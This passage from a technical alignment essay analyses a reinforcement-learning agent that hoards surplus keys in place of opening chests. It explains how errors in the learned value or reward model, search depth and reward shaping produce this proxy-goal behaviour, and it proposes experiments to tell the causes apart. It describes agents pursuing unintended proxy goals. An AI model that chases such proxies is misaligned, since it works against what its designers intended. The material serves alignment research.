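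Now suppose the reward model is right but the learned value overrates each surplus key by b. The planner scores a plan as

score = Σ γᵗ·r_t + γⁿ·[V(sₙ) + b·k(sₙ)]

where the sum runs over the first n steps, V is the true value of the situation at step n, and k is the number of surplus keys the agent holds there. The error adds γⁿ·b for each of these keys.

A deeper search shrinks the error very slowly. With γ = 0.999, the factor γⁿ is 0.99 after 10 steps and still 0.88 after 128, the length of an episode in the rebuilt game. It would take about 690 steps to fall to a half. (With γ = 0.9, it would fall to 0.12 after only 20.)

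The search must therefore reach the end of the episode, not just the chest, because only at the end is there no later value to get wrong. In the earlier example, the agent holds the one key it needs, the last chest is 5 steps away, and fetching two surplus keys adds 20 steps. A planner that looks 64 steps ahead can easily find the direct route, which scores 0.995. But it can also consider fetching both keys and then standing next to the chest until the search runs out. That plan scores γ⁶⁵ for a chest it expects to open one step later, plus 2b·γ⁶⁴ for the keys, which is more than the direct route scores if b is above about 0.03.

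The table shows how large b must be before the planner chooses the surplus keys. In the last column, the error is instead in the reward model, which predicts a reward of b each time the planner picks up a surplus key.

| Steps of search | b needed, error in the learned value | b needed, error in the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 64 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 127 | 0.065 | 0.010 |
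| 128 (whole episode) | No b is large enough | 0.010 |

An error of nearly 1 in the learned value would cause hoarding at every depth in the table except the last. The agent's behaviour could also change partway through an episode. If it replans after every step, looks 64 steps ahead and knows how much time is left, it will fetch the keys and put off opening the chest until 64 steps remain, when its search reaches the end of the episode. An observer would see it collect all the keys before opening the chest, although keys earn nothing under its reward model.

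If the error is in the reward model, a longer search reaches more keys. In the example, a 10-step search finds only the first surplus key, at step 8, while a 16-step search finds both. A search of the whole episode can plan an efficient route through every key worth the delay.

Changing the search depth can tell the two diagnoses apart. If the planner only overestimates where keys will lead, it should stop hoarding them when it searches to the end of the episode. If its reward model assigns reward to keys, the hoarding should continue and may become more thorough. A moderate increase in depth isn't a fair test because it can bring more keys within the planner's search range in both cases.

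### A bonus the agent has to pay back

The same distinction appears in reward shaping, the practice of adding bonuses to help an agent learn. A designer might give the key collector a small bonus for each key, because keys are easier to find than chests. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows which bonuses leave the best policy unchanged.

The safe bonuses come from a potential Φ, a number that the designer assigns to every situation. Moving from situation s to situation s′ earns the extra reward

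F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let the potential be 0.1 for each key the agent holds. Picking up its first key then earns 0.0999, and spending that key loses 0.1. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γ·Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²·Φ(s₂) − γ·Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀ·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every term between the first and the last cancels. The starting state is the same for every policy, so only the potential at the end can favour one policy over another. If that final potential is always zero, the bonuses change every policy's return by the same amount. Individual moves can still earn a positive bonus, but as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, no policy can raise its total by looping through the same states.

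The condition about the end of the episode is easy to overlook. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential added by the step before, but no step follows the last one to subtract what it added. This is crucial for keys and chests because the agent never uses its surplus keys. If the designer took back the bonus for a key only when the agent used it, the agent would still be rewarded for hoarding.

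The table applies four schemes to the example with one chest and two surplus keys, with γ at 0.999.

| Bonus of 0.1 per key | Return, straight to the chest | Return, surplus keys first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.995 | 0.975 |
| Paid at pickup and kept | 0.995 | 1.173 |
| Potential, with no charge for keys left at the end | 0.895 | 1.070 |
| Potential, with leftover keys charged at the end | 0.895 | 0.875 |

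The direct route is best without a bonus and remains best under the last scheme, but the other two schemes make hoarding the best policy. Ng and colleagues also prove that any bonus that doesn't come from a potential may change the best policy, unless the designer can assume more about the task.

This explains why a complete search removes one error and not the other. Sorg and colleagues prove that adding a value at the end of a search ranks plans the same way as adding the corresponding potential-based bonus along the way. A planner that overrates keys at step n corresponds to the third row, because nothing is subtracted for the keys it still holds when the search stops. If the search reaches the end of the episode, the planner corresponds to the fourth row instead. A reward model that rewards keys corresponds to the second row at any search depth.

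A similar result holds for agents that learn by trial and error. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with a potential-based bonus makes the same updates as one that receives no bonus but starts with different value estimates. Such a bonus therefore acts like a mistaken initial estimate of what keys are worth, which enough experience will correct. More experience won't remove the effect of a bonus that the agent keeps, because that bonus is part of what it is learning to maximize.

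Designers sometimes break the end-of-episode rule on purpose. Under the safe scheme, an agent that gathers keys but never opens a chest gets the same total as an agent that does nothing, so the bonus gives little lasting encouragement to gather keys. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes this drawback for tasks with a single rewarded goal. It leaves some potential at the end of the episode, giving up the guarantee for faster learning.

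### When a liking for the means helps

A bonus that the agent keeps can still help the designer if the agent is too limited to find the best policy. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010), which Langosco and colleagues cite when they discuss why agents learn proxies, describes an agent in a small grid with two boxes that contain food. The agent has to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escapes. The designers care only about how much the agent eats, but they test about 54,000 different reward functions for it.

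The best reward function also rewards opening boxes. When food was available throughout the agent's life, this function gave a reward of 0.3 to 0.7 for having just eaten and 0.1 to 0.2 for having just opened a box while hungry. The agent learned to run back and forth between the boxes and ate more over its lifetime than it did with the best function that rewarded only eating. With some other reward functions, the agent kept both boxes open even more of the time but often failed to stop and eat. Those agents resemble the key collector, except that they pursue open boxes instead of keys.

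Their second experiment shows a much larger benefit. An agent searches three corridors for a worm that stays hidden until the agent reaches it, and each time it eats the worm, a new one appears elsewhere. The agent plans thoroughly, but with a faulty model that predicts food in places where it has found food before. With a reward only for eating, it got stuck and ate about 1 worm in 10,000 steps, compared with 61 for an agent moving at random. When it also received a large bonus for actions it hadn't taken recently, it ate 409.

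Neither experiment tests planning depth. The first agent is limited by its short life and the second by its faulty model. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied the depth from 0 to 9 steps in a version of the corridors where the agent can see the worm. The bonus for neglected actions helped most at intermediate depths, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of search. At depths of 8 steps or more, the planner could always find a route to the worm, and the bonus added nothing.

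A preference for keys could help a weak planner in the same way. Suppose a planner counts only rewards within the next 5 steps. The nearest key is 4 steps away, and the nearest chest is 3 steps beyond the key. The planner finds no reward, so it moves at random. With a bonus of 0.1 for picking up a key, it goes to the key, and from there it can find the chest. A planner that looks 7 steps ahead would find the chest without the bonus.

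If the bonus stays in place, deeper search can make the agent start hoarding keys. Suppose the agent already holds a key, the last chest is 5 steps ahead, and a surplus key is 1 step behind the agent. The 5-step planner can reach only one of them, so it chooses the chest. The 7-step planner can reach both, so it fetches the useless key first, which scores 1.093 against 0.995 for going straight to the chest. The detour delays the chest by only two steps.

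The worm experiment doesn't show how serious this would be, because the researchers chose a new bonus for each depth. An agent that becomes more capable during training might keep an old bonus. For example, Brown and Young's maze agents still favoured features from their first stage of training after a second stage with a different goal.

According to Sorg and colleagues, if limited search depth is a planner's only weakness, an accurate value at the end of the search works as well as keeping any bonus. A planner with such a value can value keys purely as a means. Bonuses have an advantage when the planner also makes errors earlier in its search, for instance by trying only a sample of the possible outcomes. Guo, Singh and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search*, accordingly trained a network to supply bonuses to a sampling planner that plays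 Atari games.

In all of this work, researchers searched for a reward function that would suit a limited agent, which nobody did for the key collector. The results make it plausible that a weak agent would benefit from liking keys, but they don't show that ordinary training makes it like them.

### What a capable agent would do with the facts

If an agent collects keys in order to open chests, better planning could correct it without a new goal or further training. The agent would have a reason to stop once it could work out that the next key would open nothing. Similarly, extra thinking time let a Sokoban-playing network solve puzzles that it had failed by pushing a box too early.

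If keys are the agent's terminal goal, the same discovery gives it no reason to stop. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* makes the more general point that the training algorithm selects a model's goals, however well the model understands what its developers intended. The algorithm favours goals that produce low training loss and that the network can learn easily. Once an agent is frozen, training can no longer change its goals.

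Greater capability could still help through training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept that a more capable agent could do more harm with a wrong goal, but they also expect more capable systems to be better adversaries, able to find or build the rare maps where pursuing the wrong goal loses reward. The correction would then come from new training data rather than the agent's own insight.

It isn't clear what a better planner would be for the original key collector. Langosco and colleagues gave it no separate search that an engineer could deepen. Its network may have learned to plan internally, as Bush and colleagues' Sokoban network did. They found that the Sokoban network sometimes formed routes from boxes to targets even on boards with no player to carry them out. But an engineer can't simply deepen that kind of internal search in a network without memory. The obvious alternative is to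 train a larger network, which would be a different agent and might learn a different goal.

### Varying the depth on a key collector

No one appears to have run this experiment on keys and chests, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied search depth on any agent with a misgeneralized goal. Brown and Young trained 298 agents, but none uses explicit search. The Sokoban studies varied thinking time, but in a game where the learned goal matches the intended one.

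The experiment looks feasible. A researcher could train a planner with a separate transition model, reward model and learned value on maps where keys are scarce, then test it on maps with ten keys and three chests. The planner could search over the order in which to visit the 13 objects. Searching over single moves is impractical, since four possible moves at each of 128 steps give 4¹²⁸ sequences. In the search over objects, there are 2¹³ combinations of objects the agent may already have taken and 13 objects it may have visited last, or about 106,000 cases. Also tracking the time would multiply this by 128, to about 14 million, which a computer can handle.

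| Fault | Search stops short | Search covers the whole episode |
|---|---|---|
| Learned value overrates surplus keys | Hoards | Stops hoarding |
| Reward model pays for keys | Hoards keys within range | Hoards by an efficient route |
| Transition model predicts chests that aren't there | Hoards | Hoards until someone corrects the model |

The last row means that hoarding under a full search doesn't prove that keys are the goal. A planner trained where chests were plentiful might hoard keys because it expects to find another chest. As with Skipper, the researcher would need to check where the planner predicts reward.

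Deeper search can also add errors. Sorg and colleagues point out that a planner that samples possible outcomes gets noisy estimates, and that choosing the highest of several noisy estimates tends to overrate the chosen plan. Both problems grow with depth. An increase in hoarding might therefore come from noise, so the researcher should repeat the test with the game's exact rules in place of the learned transition model.

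Lowering the discount factor would be easier than deepening the search, but it wouldn't separate the diagnoses, because both agents might stop hoarding keys. At γ = 0.9, an error in the learned value fades within a few dozen steps. The 20-step detour also lowers the discounted return so much that a planner whose reward model assigns reward to keys would refuse it unless the bias were very large.

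An easier first step would be to return to the corridors with the visible worm. The researcher would choose the best bonus for a planner that looks 3 steps ahead, keep that bonus fixed, and increase the depth to 8. The planner could then always find the worm without the bonus. If it ate fewer worms than an 8-step planner without the bonus, the difference would measure how much the bonus reduces performance once it is no longer needed.
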